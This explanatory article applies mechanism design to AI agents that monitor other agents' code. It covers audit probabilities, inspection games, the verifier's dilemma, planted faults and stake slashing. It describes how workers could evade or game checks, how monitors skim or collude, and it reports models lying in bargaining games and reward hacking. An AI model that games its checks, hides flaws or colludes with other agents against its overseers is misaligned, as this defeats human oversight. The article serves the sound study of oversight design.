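# Mechanism design for allocating oversight among many AI agents

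## What is oversight among AI agents, and what can mechanism design say about it?

Oversight among AI agents is the use of some AI systems to check the work and conduct of others. An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions toward a task with some independence, such as editing files, running programs or sending messages. A *worker* is an agent whose output somebody checks, and a *monitor* is an agent that does the checking. *Mechanism design* is a branch of economics in which researchers design rules for people or firms that have their own aims and know things the rule-maker does not, and try to prove what such rules can and cannot achieve. Typical subjects are auctions, tax audits and employment contracts. A company that runs a hundred programming agents and can look closely at only a few of them has much the same problem as a tax office that can audit only a few returns. One difference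 is that the company's monitors may be the same kind of system as the workers they check.

### Why agents check one another

The reason is volume, and software is a well-documented case. Programmers submit changes to shared code as "pull requests", and by custom a colleague reads each one before it goes in. AI agents now write changes faster than colleagues can read them. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a product announcement from March 2026, reported that code per engineer at the company had grown 200% in a year, and described pull requests being skimmed rather than read closely. By October, Anthropic's model Claude was writing roughly 90% of the code of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

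Other firms report the same shortage of review capacity. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. In the survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery, and 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI review tools, sponsored the survey, so there is reason to view the 45% figure with some suspicion. But *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026), which draws on 2,590 survey responses and 24 interviews at one large software company, also found that AI-assisted writing puts more load on reviewers.

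Anthropic responded with more agents, sending a team of them to nearly every pull request. The agents look for bugs in parallel, verify each suspected bug to weed out false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. The share of pull requests that drew substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and generally costs $15 to $25. In March a human still had to approve every change, but *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (InfoQ, 2026) describes a process in which human approval depends on the risk. In November the company released another set of review agents, Claude Ship, in beta. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) presents it as an attempt to shift the bottleneck.

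Adding reviewers may not be enough. In Murphy-Hill's survey, people who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume. This is only a correlation, and it could hide a real benefit if the most overloaded teams adopt AI review first. One of the strategies developers found most useful was directing reviewers' attention to the most important concerns, and mechanism design can help decide how to allocate that scarce attention.

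Outside software, the argument is more of a forecast. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026), a study of corruption among cooperating agents, is based on the expectation that future systems of agents will carry out too many transactions for people to oversee directly.

### A hundred changes, twenty checks

We use one example throughout. A company runs 100 coding agents, and each submits one change a day. Checking one change thoroughly takes 1 unit of computing. The company has 20 units a day, so it can check 20 changes and must accept the other 80 unchecked.

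If the company picks the 20 at random, every change faces an *audit probability* (the chance of a thorough check) of 0.2. Suppose five changes each day contain a serious flaw, and a thorough check always finds it. The company then catches one of the five on average, and on roughly one day in three it catches none.

The numbers are stylised, since Anthropic's agents review nearly every change. Large or complex changes get more agents and a deeper read, while trivial ones get a light pass. Somebody still has to decide how closely to review each change, and in the survey Kerner describes, 68% said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny.

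The company has to decide whom to monitor and how much. It could spread its checks evenly, or concentrate them on risky changes and on workers with poor records. CodeRabbit takes the second approach with its human engineers, its chief executive told Kerner. Most low-risk changes ship without human review, and CodeRabbit tracks the defects each engineer introduces. An engineer who ships risky changes without asking for review loses that freedom until their record improves. This approach sends checks where flaws are likely and also gives people a reason to avoid flaws.

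An oversight mechanism also has to elicit truthful reports. A worker may know that it skipped a test or guessed at a requirement, and a monitor may know that it only skimmed the work, but neither has an obvious reason to say so. A worker that admits doubt prompts a check of its work, and a monitor's report of "no fault found" looks the same whether it skimmed or read every line.

The company also has to assign its 20 available checks to particular monitors. One monitor may be good at spotting security holes and another at database errors, and the company may not know which is which. It can assign the checks itself, let the monitors compete for them, or let each monitor choose.

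These decisions depend on one another. The company could use honest reports of doubt to decide where to make its 20 checks, but the chance of being checked is a large part of what could make those reports honest.

### The concepts

The *principal* is the person or organisation that the agents work for and that sets the rules, which here is the company. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that teams of AI agents fit the standard economic model of delegation, in which the delegate knows more than the principal and may have different goals. Economists distinguish two problems that can arise in this model. With hidden information, the principal does not know what the agent is like before handing over the task, such as whether a worker can write safe database code. With hidden action, the principal cannot see what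 the agent does afterwards, such as whether it ran the tests.

Rauba and colleagues illustrate hidden action with a gold mine. A rich find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500, and hard work raises the chance of a rich find from one third to two thirds. The employer cannot see how hard the miner works. Under a fixed wage the miner shirks, and the employer's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus paid only on a rich find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the employer's expected profit to about $1,433.

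Rauba and colleagues give three reasons why some information about a software agent stays hidden from its owner. Each agent works from its own limited window of text, which a supervising agent does not automatically see. Nobody can yet determine a model's aims from its billions of parameters. And the principal may see only part of an agent's reasoning, or an explanation composed afterward. The company could store every step each worker takes, but it lacks the resources to read them all.

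An agent's *type* is what it privately knows about itself: its aims, abilities, costs and information. One worker in the example might be able to write correct payment code but prefer to finish quickly. A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns agents' reports and actions into decisions and rewards. The company might ask every worker whether it doubts its change, check the changes that workers doubt first, choose the rest at random, and penalise any worker that reported no doubts about a change that turns out to be faulty. The decision part picks the 20 changes to check, and the reward part sets the penalty.

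A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Such an outcome is stable, but it can be bad. Suppose the company checks the same 20 workers every day, all the workers know which, and each would rather make the effort to work carefully than face the penalty for a flaw. Then it is a Nash equilibrium for those 20 to work carefully and the other 80 to work carelessly. The 20 gain nothing by slacking because the penalty outweighs the effort saved, and the other 80 have no reason to take care when nobody checks their work.

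A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if each agent does best by reporting truthfully and doing as asked, given that the others do. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, insist on both halves, because AI agents act as well as report. Leaving out the agent's uncertainty about the state of the world, their condition for a single agent comes to this:

u(a, t) + r(t, a) ≥ u(a′, t) + r(t′, a′)

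Here t is the agent's true type and a is the action the principal recommends to that type. The function u gives the agent's own payoff, and r gives the reward the principal attaches. The inequality must hold for every combination of a type t′ the agent could claim to be and an action a′ it could take. It therefore also covers double deviations, in which an agent lies and then disobeys. A worker in the example might call its change routine, avoid the check, and then put in the shortcut it had planned. A scheme that deters obedient agents from lying and honest agents from disobeying could still fail to deter an agent from doing both.

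Under the *revelation principle*, the principal loses nothing by considering only incentive-compatible mechanisms. It can replace any equilibrium of any mechanism with a direct mechanism, in which it asks each agent for its type, works out what an agent of that type would have said and done in that equilibrium, and recommends and rewards exactly that. An agent that lied or disobeyed under the new rules would only be copying a move already available under the old ones. That move did not benefit the agent under the old rules, so the agent has no reason to make it under the new ones.

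So if the company has built a routine of self-assessments, appeals and spot checks, it could get the same result by asking each worker directly about its change and basing checks and rewards on the answers. The principle is more useful for showing what is impossible, because if no truthful scheme can keep flaws below some level with 20 checks, no other scheme can either.

Bergemann and colleagues had to adapt the argument because AI agents cannot imitate one another freely. In their model, an agent can hide a capability it has but cannot fake one it lacks. For example, a strong programmer can deliberately fail a test that a weak one is unable to pass. The proof still holds as long as any agent that can pose as a weaker type could also have sent that type's messages under the original rules. The principle guarantees that honest and obedient behavior is one equilibrium, but the same rules may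 have others that the principal would like much less.

An *auction* is a mechanism in which the reports are bids and the rules turn bids into an allocation and payments. The company could have monitors bid for each of the 20 checks by stating how likely they are to find a flaw. If the winner gains credit and pays nothing, every monitor has reason to overstate its skill, so honest bidding depends mostly on the payment rule.

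The *price of anarchy* measures how much value the principal loses by letting agents choose for themselves. It is the value of the worst equilibrium as a share of the best achievable value (some authors use the inverse). For example, the best assignment of 20 checks might find four of the day's five flaws. If monitors chose what to check, they might crowd onto the same few changes and find only two flaws in the worst equilibrium. The price of anarchy would then be one half.

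### Where the work comes from

Economists have studied oversight for decades, and have long worried about who checks the checkers. Leonid Hurwicz, a founder of mechanism design, addressed that question in a 2008 paper, "But Who Will Guard the Guardians?". Computer scientists took up the problem as norm monitoring, the detection of rule-breaking among interacting programs. In 2014, Fagundes and others proposed funding monitoring with fines, but fines do little to deter a program that can leave and return under a new name. To avoid the burden of checking a large system centrally, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, instead charged agents a token to post content and paid them tokens for catching bad posts. They proved that this yields perfect enforcement when violations are accidental, and that perfect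 enforcement is impossible when violations are deliberate, though the designer can still make them as rare as it likes.

Those agents were mathematical idealisations. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) turned to modern AI systems and classified the ways groups of them fail as miscoordination, conflict or collusion. They also observed that many AI safety proposals already pit one system against another, though they are not presented as multi-agent schemes. The paper by Rauba and colleagues followed in January 2026, and in September Bergemann and colleagues published the first general theory of mechanism design for AI agents whose aims and abilities are both unknown, including ways to score agents against one another and to let a weaker monitor regulate a stronger worker. Their model is static, but *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent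 Environments* (October 2026) extends the approach to relationships that unfold over time and treats monitoring capacity explicitly. The field is young, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals, *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, still lists mechanism design against collusion as work to be done.

### Four assumptions

The results that a company would most like to borrow lean, in different combinations, on four assumptions about the agents.

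1. Agents respond to rewards. For an AI agent a reward may be a training signal that makes some conduct more likely, or a change in what the principal permits it to do. Bergemann and colleagues do not require that an agent literally want anything, and allow "preferences" to be shorthand for coherent choices. But the choices must shift when the rewards do. If a monitor skims regardless of what follows, no schedule of penalties will make it read.

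2. Each agent decides for itself. The test for a Nash equilibrium changes one agent's choice and holds the others fixed. That is natural for a hundred separate taxpayers. It is less natural for a hundred workers that may all be copies of one model, and Hammond and colleagues point out how easily software can be duplicated.

3. Their information differs. A second reader is worth paying for if it can notice what the first one missed. Separate tasks and separate context windows give agents some private knowledge, but a monitor that shares the worker's training may share its blind spots too.

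4. They cannot make side deals. A worker and a monitor could trade favours, each passing the other's bad work. Alechina and colleagues proved that their token scheme withstands coalitions up to a chosen size, whereas Bergemann and colleagues leave the deterrence of collusion to future work. For safety schemes that set one AI system to watch another, Hammond and colleagues regard collusion as immediately fatal, and in 2025 they could find very few studies of how well such schemes resist it.

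## Do AI agents respond to incentives as the theory assumes?

A tax office can largely assume that taxpayers respond to incentives, because they like to keep their money, but a company that runs AI agents first has to work out what it could offer them or take away.

### What can serve as a reward

One possible incentive is a training signal. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts at a task and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The model need not know about the scoring. Another possible incentive is a payoff described in the agent's instructions, such as a loss of 50 points for every flaw that a check finds. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the points matter only if the model takes them into account when deciding what to do. The company can also give the agent something it can use,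 such as computing time or permission to merge code without review.

Mechanism design results differ in what they require of these rewards. Bergemann and colleagues have a scheme for scoring agents against one another that needs rewards that can be any size and that the principal loses nothing by giving. A training signal comes close, since a score is only a number. Computing time does not, because in the example of the 100 coding agents, every unit that the company gives a monitor as a prize comes out of the 20 it has for checks. An auction with payments needs a currency that bidders would rather keep, because a bidder that loses nothing by paying can bid anything. Audits need a penalty that makes careless work less likely, either through training or through the agent's own calculation. Permissions depend least on how the agent responds to incentives. If software blocks an action, the agent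 cannot take it, whatever its aims, although those aims still affect its choice among the remaining actions.

It is hard to deter an agent with fines if it keeps no account. Suppose the company fines a worker 50 points for a flawed change. The worker is a single model session that lasts only as long as the task. It holds no balance and buys nothing with points, and the next session won't remember the fine. The company can keep the account itself and attach consequences to it, such as giving future sessions fewer permissions. But those consequences fall on later sessions, so they deter the present one only if it cares what happens to its successors. The company can instead use the fine in training, which changes the weights that later sessions run on and doesn't require any session to care about its successors.

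### Promised money and stated penalties

Pay that exists only in the prompt seems to have very little effect on how well models perform. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a grid. The models got 68.1% of answers right when told there was no pay and 68.6% when promised $0.50 per correct answer, a difference that was not statistically significant.

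Belotti and colleagues explain this by arguing that a model has no effort to hold back, because each query sets off a fixed computation. That is probably too strong, since many current models can vary how much they reason before they answer. The experimenters had already set the adjustable ones to "high", with a cap on length, so a bonus had little room to increase their reasoning. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a small model, Mistral 7B, wrote slightly longer answers when threatened with a loss of money (470 tokens, or units of text, against 452), but not better ones. A promise of money slightly lowered its performance. Both prompts raised the motivation that the model reported beforehand, so its self-reports predicted its behavior poorly.

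Penalties can work if they change which action scores best. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models in 13,590 scenarios. In one game, two agents split 100 tokens in proportion to the value each claims to place on them, so exaggerating increases an agent's share. The experimenters then subtracted a penalty for misstatement from the agents' payoffs. At a penalty of 250, where lying could never increase an agent's payoff, the five reasoning models almost stopped lying. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model not built for step-by-step reasoning, barely changed. It also had the lowest overall lie rate in the game.

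In four other tasks, the instructions only restated or stressed a goal the agent already had, and its behaviour changed much less. Average sensitivity to incentives, on a standardised scale, was 0.250 in the bargaining game and between 0.010 and 0.079 in the other four tasks. Zaman and colleagues conclude that stating an incentive in a prompt does not bind an agent to it.

That conclusion is tentative because the scales are not directly comparable across tasks and the averages hide large differences between models. In an email-sorting task with only a verbal incentive, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 had sensitivities of about 0.2, while the other four models hardly reacted. The bargaining penalty was also only part of a game's score, and no model lost anything outside the game. For the company, this suggests that telling a monitor "you are graded on accuracy" will often do little to change its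 behavior. An explicit payoff rule is more likely to change it, at least with models that work through the arithmetic.

### What "AI preferences" could mean

Proofs in mechanism design assume that every agent has preferences, but it is debatable whether a language model has any. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that "preferences" can be read literally, metaphorically or normatively.

On a literal reading, a model's preferences are whatever training has reinforced. But nobody can simply infer them from the training, because developers first reward a model for predicting text and then modify it in complicated ways, and it may end up pursuing a goal that nobody intended. Bergemann and colleagues accept this and treat the preferences as unknown to the principal. Perhaps a harder problem is that, in the condition for incentive compatibility, the principal varies the reward r while the agent's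 own payoff u stays fixed. If r is a training signal and preferences are whatever training reinforces, changing r also changes u.

The metaphorical or "as-if" reading treats preferences as shorthand for coherent choices. Bergemann and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2023), who found that GPT's choices often passed standard tests of consistency, and Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who found that larger models' choices were more often transitive (a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that measured preferences can depend on the prompt, so their results hold for a given prompt. But an agent usually learns a mechanism's rules from its prompt, so a new rule may change the preferences the designer was relying on. Models also don't seem to have a stable disposition across tasks. Zaman and colleagues ranked their six models by how much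 each manipulated others when permitted to, and the rankings from different tasks were almost uncorrelated (0.055 on average).

The normative reading treats coherent preferences as a benchmark that strong systems should approach once they compete in markets. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with what it started with and less money. This is a forecast about future systems, so a company can't use it to predict how its present monitors will behave. The argument also assumes that the agent has something to lose. An agent with no money of its own can repeat the swaps indefinitely, and it is then under pressure to be coherent only if its owner might replace it.

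The as-if reading is the most useful of these for a company, because researchers can test it. They can put models into a game with a known best strategy and see whether the models play it.

### Bidding in auctions

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, gave three agents private values such as 40, 65 and 90 and ran the auction 30 times with each of two models. The agent that valued the item most won every run with both models. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly 90 all 30 times. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B's winning bid ranged from 75 to 100 and was exactly 90 once.

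The right agent could win every time despite untruthful bids because the agents' values were far apart. If the runner-up bids around 65, a bid of 75 still wins, and the winner's own bid does not affect the price. If the runner-up had valued the item at 80 and bid that amount, the bid of 75 would have lost and the item would have gone to the wrong agent. As Albayaydh and Zhao point out, anyone who tracked only who got the item would have missed the difference between the models. A company could also swap one model for another and lose truthful bidding without noticing. The test is small, with two models from one family, and the experimenters had to rerun one model's auctions after finding that their software misread its bids. But the gap between 30 out of 30 and 1 out of 30 is hard to attribute to chance.

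In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) examined why models misbid. Four older models, with values between $0 and $49, underbid by $0.5 to $5.3 on average. In many of their written plans, the models aimed to bid just below their true value to keep a profit. That makes sense if winners pay their own bids, but it is a mistake in a second-price auction. GPT-4o bid between 82% and 88% of its value whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid, even though the incentives differ across those auctions.

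How the auction was presented made a large difference to the bids. When the experimenters replaced sealed bids with a rising price and each agent only had to choose whether to stay or leave, the average shortfall dropped to between $0.1 and $1.2. A short explanation that a bid decides whether the bidder wins, not what it pays, cut the average error from $3.20 to $1.95. Asking the models to think about what their opponents would do made their bids worse.

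Newer models did much better, with an exception. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini made essentially no errors. Claude Sonnet 5 also bid exactly its true value until Zhu and colleagues reworded the rule to describe the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids. Its bids then missed its true value by $8.7 on average. In 145 plans, mostly under the new wording, it had formally derived the best bid for the wrong kind of auction, one in which winners pay their own bids. The payoffs were the same under both wordings, so the incentives cannot explain the change.

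### Ranking options in a matching market

Matching mechanisms assign participants to places, such as students to schools, using the rankings that participants submit. A company could use one to assign monitors to checks. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested five such mechanisms with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each market had five applicants and five places, every agent knew everyone's preferences, and each setting ran 100 times.

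Under deferred acceptance, each school provisionally keeps its best applicant so far, and rejected students move on to their next choice. A student loses nothing by naming a popular school first, so an honest ranking is always best. In the two markets that matched an earlier experiment with people, the models ranked honestly 95% of the time, compared with about 55% for the people. Under the Boston mechanism, schools make their acceptances final in each round, so a student rejected by a popular first choice may find that the second choice has filled up. The models often misreported their preferences under this mechanism, and those that did tended to get better places. This is some of the better evidence that models respond to incentives, because they misreported more often when doing so could help them.

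Agents followed the theory less closely under some other conditions. In top trading cycles, students in effect swap their priorities at different schools, and honesty is again optimal. Gemini was honest only about 70% to 90% of the time, less often than under a modified version of deferred acceptance in which lying can benefit a student. Honesty also varied with the setting described in the prompt, even when the rules and preferences were the same. Averaged over all five mechanisms, agents reported honestly 58% of the time when the prompt described a job market and 62% when it described schools or nurseries.

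Hoshino and colleagues also noticed that the agents sometimes named a mechanism and its optimal strategy in their reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither. They suggest that designers could exploit this by publishing explanations of their rules for models to learn from. The finding is also a reason for caution about oversight. Deferred acceptance dates from 1962 and has a large literature, so a model that plays it well may still misread a company's new scheme for rewarding monitors, which has none.

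### Sharing a resource

In the Kelly game, agents bid for a divisible resource, and each receives a share in proportion to its bid. If the whole resource is worth 2 to every agent, agent i's payoff is

2xᵢ / (xᵢ + x₋ᵢ) − xᵢ

where xᵢ is its own bid and x₋ᵢ is the sum of the others' bids. With two agents, the Nash equilibrium is for both to bid 0.5. Each gets half the resource, worth 1, and has 0.5 left after paying. If both bid 0.1 instead, they still get half each but have 0.9 left. That is not an equilibrium of a single round, since an agent facing a bid of 0.1 does best by bidding about 0.35, which raises its payoff to about 1.21 and cuts the other's to about 0.35.

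Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, ran this game with agents based on Gemini Pro. Agents told to maximise their payoff in the current round settled at the Nash equilibrium, as theory predicts. The experimenters then gave them ten rounds and a prompt that pointed out the gains from low bids, suggested using a low bid as a signal, and advised punishing anyone who took advantage. The agents ended up close to the best joint outcome, and their written reasoning relied heavily on fairness.

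The cooperation was fragile. In a similar game where agents chose how much to produce, they began to defect in the next-to-last round and acted purely in their own interest in the last. With more than two agents, cooperation failed when each could see only the total of the bids, even though the total contains everything that affects an agent's payoff.

The good outcome here owed a lot to the prompt and to ideas of fairness, since the incentives within a single round worked against it. It was also good only for the bidders. Yao and colleagues count bids as a loss, so the agents gain whenever they all bid less. A principal that collects the bids, or uses them to learn who needs the resource most, might call the same behaviour bid-rigging.

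A good overall result is therefore weak evidence that the incentives worked. If flaws become rarer after the company introduces fines, the workers may be running on a more careful model, or the announcement may have reminded them to run their tests. The company could find out by varying the fine across otherwise identical workers and checking whether larger fines lead to fewer flaws.

### Told about a mechanism, or trained under it

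The agents in all of these experiments read about a mechanism in a prompt and had no training under it. Such an agent has to understand the rule, give weight to the payoff and work out the best response. Claude Sonnet 5 had trouble with the rule when its wording changed, and Llama 3.3 70B apparently did not weigh the penalty.

Training does not depend on any of these steps. If a monitor loses score whenever the developer catches it skimming, skimming should become rarer over thousands of attempts, whether or not the monitor could explain why. A penalty applied one time in five changes the weights, on average, about as much as a penalty a fifth the size applied every time. So a model that ignores a fine described in its instructions might still learn from the same fine in training.

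Training has its own risks because it reinforces whatever scores well. If hiding a flaw scores as well as avoiding it, the worker may learn to hide flaws. A trained agent may also keep its old habits when the rules change, while an agent that reads and understands its instructions can adapt at once. There is less direct evidence about agents trained under oversight mechanisms than there is from prompts. Bergemann and colleagues cite one encouraging case, by Kenton and colleagues (2026), in which a second model criticised the acting model's work before a judge model set the training reward. This reduced reward hacking, meaning high scores earned without doing the task properly. But a company that rents its agents from a developer often cannot retrain them, and can use only instructions, permissions and a choice of model.

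## How often must work be checked, and what keeps the checkers checking?

Suppose the company has found a penalty that its agents respond to, either in training or in their own reasoning. It still has to decide how many of the 100 changes to check each day and give its monitors a reason to check them properly.

### The deterrence condition

Say that a worker gains 2 from careless work, in whatever units its rewards come in, and loses 10 if a check exposes the carelessness. If the company checks each change with probability p, carelessness costs the worker 10p on average, so careful work is at least as good for the worker once 10p reaches 2. For any gain g and penalty P, the condition is

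pP ≥ g

The audit probability must therefore be at least g/P. Here that is 0.2, which requires all 20 of the checks the company can make each day. At 0.2 the worker is indifferent, so the company would want to check slightly more often.

In this version the worker keeps its gain of 2 even after a check exposes it. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, study audits between two language-model agents and assume that an agent loses its gain when an audit detects a false report. If D is the chance of detection, V the gain and L the penalty, their condition (leaving out the cost of writing the reports) is

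D(V + L) ≥ V

With the same numbers, D must be at least 2/12, or 17 checks a day. The company can make three fewer checks a day by ensuring that a worker gains nothing from a change that fails.

Imperfect checks raise the requirement. If a check finds only a share d of careless work, the condition becomes pdP ≥ g. At d = 0.8, the company needs 25 checks and has 20. If checks also wrongly condemn careful work with probability f, careful workers are penalized too. The condition then becomes p(d − f)P ≥ g, because workers are deterred only by the extra risk of penalty that carelessness brings. With f = 0.1, the company needs 29 checks.

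Raising the penalty to 100 would cut the requirement to two checks a day, but penalties deter only deliberate carelessness. If the day's five flaws are honest mistakes, two random checks would find one about every ten days. A larger penalty also makes false alarms more harmful, and the company can take from an agent only what the agent has. If the most it can take is 4, it needs 50 checks a day.

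The token scheme of Alechina and colleagues covers the extreme case, in which the principal cannot levy fines and can only discard bad work. A good submission is worth 1 to its author, a bad one that gets through is worth κ (more than 1), and a discarded one is worth nothing. If the principal checks a fraction p of submissions, bad work is worth (1 − p)κ on average, which is more than good work is worth unless p is at least 1 − 1/κ. If a careless change is worth 3 to the worker and a careful one 1, the gain from carelessness is again 2, but the company now has to check two thirds of all changes.

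### What repetition changes

Workers submit changes every day, and this repetition can make deterrence harder or easier. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) shows how repetition can make deterrence harder in AI computing markets, where customers pay independent providers to run a particular language model. A provider can save money by secretly running a cheaper model, so it posts a deposit, or *stake*. A verifier re-runs a random share of the queries, and if the answers disagree, the system confiscates part of the stake, a penalty called *slashing*.

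The usual security test is the deterrence condition with a new penalty:

cαS ≥ Δ

Here c is the audit probability, α the fraction of the stake that the system slashes, S the stake and Δ the saving from cheating in one round. Each slash shrinks the stake, and with it the next penalty, while the saving stays the same. With a stake of 20, a slash of one half, a saving of 2 and an audit probability of 0.2, the first penalty is 10, which just satisfies the test, but the second is 5 and the third 2.5. If the relationship lasts 20 rounds on average, a provider that always cheats saves 40 and pays only about 14 in penalties.

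Shang and colleagues show that honesty over the long run requires at least

cαS ≥ Δ(1 + δcα/(1 − δ))

where δ is roughly the probability that the relationship survives another round. In the example δ is 0.95 and the bracket comes to 2.9, so the provider would have to post 58 instead of 20. The correction is much smaller when checks are rare: with 1% audits and 20% slashing it is 3.8%. For three existing systems, Shang and colleagues calculate that cheating would still raise a provider's profit by between 1.5% and 8.2%. Expelling providers whose stake falls too low barely helps, because at typical settings a cheater survives between 9 and 44 failed audits first.

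Taking the whole stake at the first offence solves the problem, since the cheater loses its future income along with its deposit. But re-running a model on different hardware can give slightly different numbers, so an honest provider could lose both over a rounding error. Shang and colleagues instead propose auditing suspicious providers more often, taking more of the stake from those with bad records, and keeping the stake at risk for a while after a provider asks to leave. In one deliberately difficult setting, auditing based on suspicion cut the baseline audit rate needed from 37% to 14.5%. This approach relies on cheating leaving some statistical trace. If a cheaper model matched the original on every signal, the scheme would be no better than blind auditing.

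Penalties can therefore be harsher when a check is better at telling cheating from chance. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that tolerates rounding differences. A provider's result becomes final if nobody challenges it within a set time. If somebody does, the system freezes the provider's deposit, and the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single mathematical operation, which a calculation or a small committee can settle. Using thresholds measured on real hardware, the system raised no false alarms in tests on four models and stopped every attack. But it checks only whether the agreed model ran on the agreed input, and nobody has an equally clear-cut test of whether a code change is good.

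A company that halves a worker's permissions after each offence has the same problem as the staking systems, because the worker has less to lose each time. If the company withdraws the permissions permanently instead, repeated work helps it deter offences. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* treats future permissions as an incentive in this way. If careful work is worth 1 a day to a worker and the arrangement has a 95% chance of lasting another day, the worker's future in it is worth 19. With 11 checks a day and no fine, the company could then deter an offence that would gain the worker 2, provided the worker cares about its future.

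### Spot checks between two language models

Bańka and Chudziak tried random audits on two agents running on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. One agent played a trader who knew the real purpose and risk of each proposed trade. The other played a risk manager who approved or rejected it. In one condition, the trader attached claims that software could check, such as a claim that the risk was within the limit. In the other, it submitted only the trade. The experimenters varied the chance of an audit and how many of the four types of claim each audit covered.

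Without the claims, the risk manager rejected many borderline trades that were within the limits. Adding the claims brought approvals back up, and the risk manager still rarely approved bad trades at any audit rate or budget. Bańka and Chudziak conclude that a few random checks can be enough to preserve safety.

The result is weaker evidence that the checks deterred anything, because bad approvals did not become more common as audits became rarer. The risk manager also had a rule to reject ambiguous trades that lacked checkable claims, and that rule could explain much of the safety by itself. Requiring checkable claims still seems worth copying. If a worker must state in a fixed format which tests it ran, the company can easily verify the statement.

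A random draw triggered the audits in this experiment, so the risk manager never had to decide whether checking was worth the effort. Shang and colleagues likewise assume an honest verifier in their main model.

### The verifier's dilemma

The checker is often another model. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes having one frontier AI agent monitor another as typical. A company can ensure that a monitor runs, but it can't easily tell how carefully the monitor checks the work.

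Economists model this as an *inspection game*. Suppose that a close reading always exposes careless work, and that the monitor loses 1 by reading closely and gains 10 by exposing careless work. The worker's payoffs are as before. Each cell gives the worker's payoff, then the monitor's.

| | Monitor reads closely | Monitor skims |
|---|---|---|
| Worker is careful | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Worker is careless | −8, 9 | 2, 0 |

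No cell is stable. If the monitor always reads closely, the worker is careful. But then the monitor finds nothing and does better by skimming, so the worker does better by being careless, and the monitor does better by reading closely again. The only Nash equilibrium is *mixed*, meaning that each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options. The monitor reads closely with probability 0.2, which leaves the worker indifferent. The worker is careless with probability 0.1, because the monitor's expected reward for reading closely, 10 times the chance that the worker is careless, then equals the 1 that close reading subtracts from its payoff.

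Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. If the company doubles the worker's penalty to 20, the monitor reads half as often and the worker is no more careful than before, so the share of changes with an unnoticed flaw rises from 8% to 9%. To make the worker more careful, the company has to reward the monitor more for finding flaws. Doubling that reward halves the rate of carelessness.

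The same reasoning explains why Alechina and colleagues found perfect enforcement impossible when violations are deliberate. If every violation failed, nobody would attempt one. Monitors earn tokens only for finding violations, so they would stop looking, and violations would become worthwhile again. This is the *verifier's dilemma*, in which checking produces good behaviour, which then removes the reason to check.

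The dilemma goes away if the company can commit to its checks. A monitor that was certain to read slightly more than one change in five, whatever it expected to find, would keep every worker careful. So the company needs to keep the monitor reading closely even when the workers are behaving well.

### Planted faults

To keep a monitor checking, the economist David Rahman proposed in "But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?" (2012) that the principal secretly arrange for some work to be bad and reward the monitor for reporting it. Even a monitor that trusts the workers completely then can't conclude that there is nothing to find. Because the principal knows where the faults are, it can tell whether the monitor looked.

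Suppose reading an item closely takes the monitor one unit of effort, and missing a planted fault brings a penalty equal to 10 units. If a share s of the items contain a planted fault, the average penalty for skimming an item is 10s units. The monitor reads closely when 10s is at least 1, so the company must plant a fault in at least one item in ten. With a penalty of 100 units, one item in a hundred would be enough.

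Planted faults use up checks. If two of the company's 20 daily checks go to planted items, 18 are left for the 100 real changes, and the audit probability drops to 0.18, which is too low to deter a worker with a gain of 2 and a penalty of 10. The company would have to raise the penalty to a little over 11 or run two more checks a day.

The faults must also be hard enough to find. If close reading finds 90% of them and skimming finds 40%, close reading raises the monitor's chance of finding a fault by only 50 percentage points, and the company must plant a fault in one item in five. Faults that a skim always catches give the monitor no incentive to read closely, however many there are.

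A monitor could catch every planted fault by flagging everything, so false alarms must also carry a penalty. Alechina and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that a monitor can back up a genuine finding with evidence that takes almost no time to verify. For code, that evidence could be a failing test, but it would be harder to provide for a vague complaint about poor design. Planted faults also address only laziness, and monitors that take bribes or have their own aims need other remedies.

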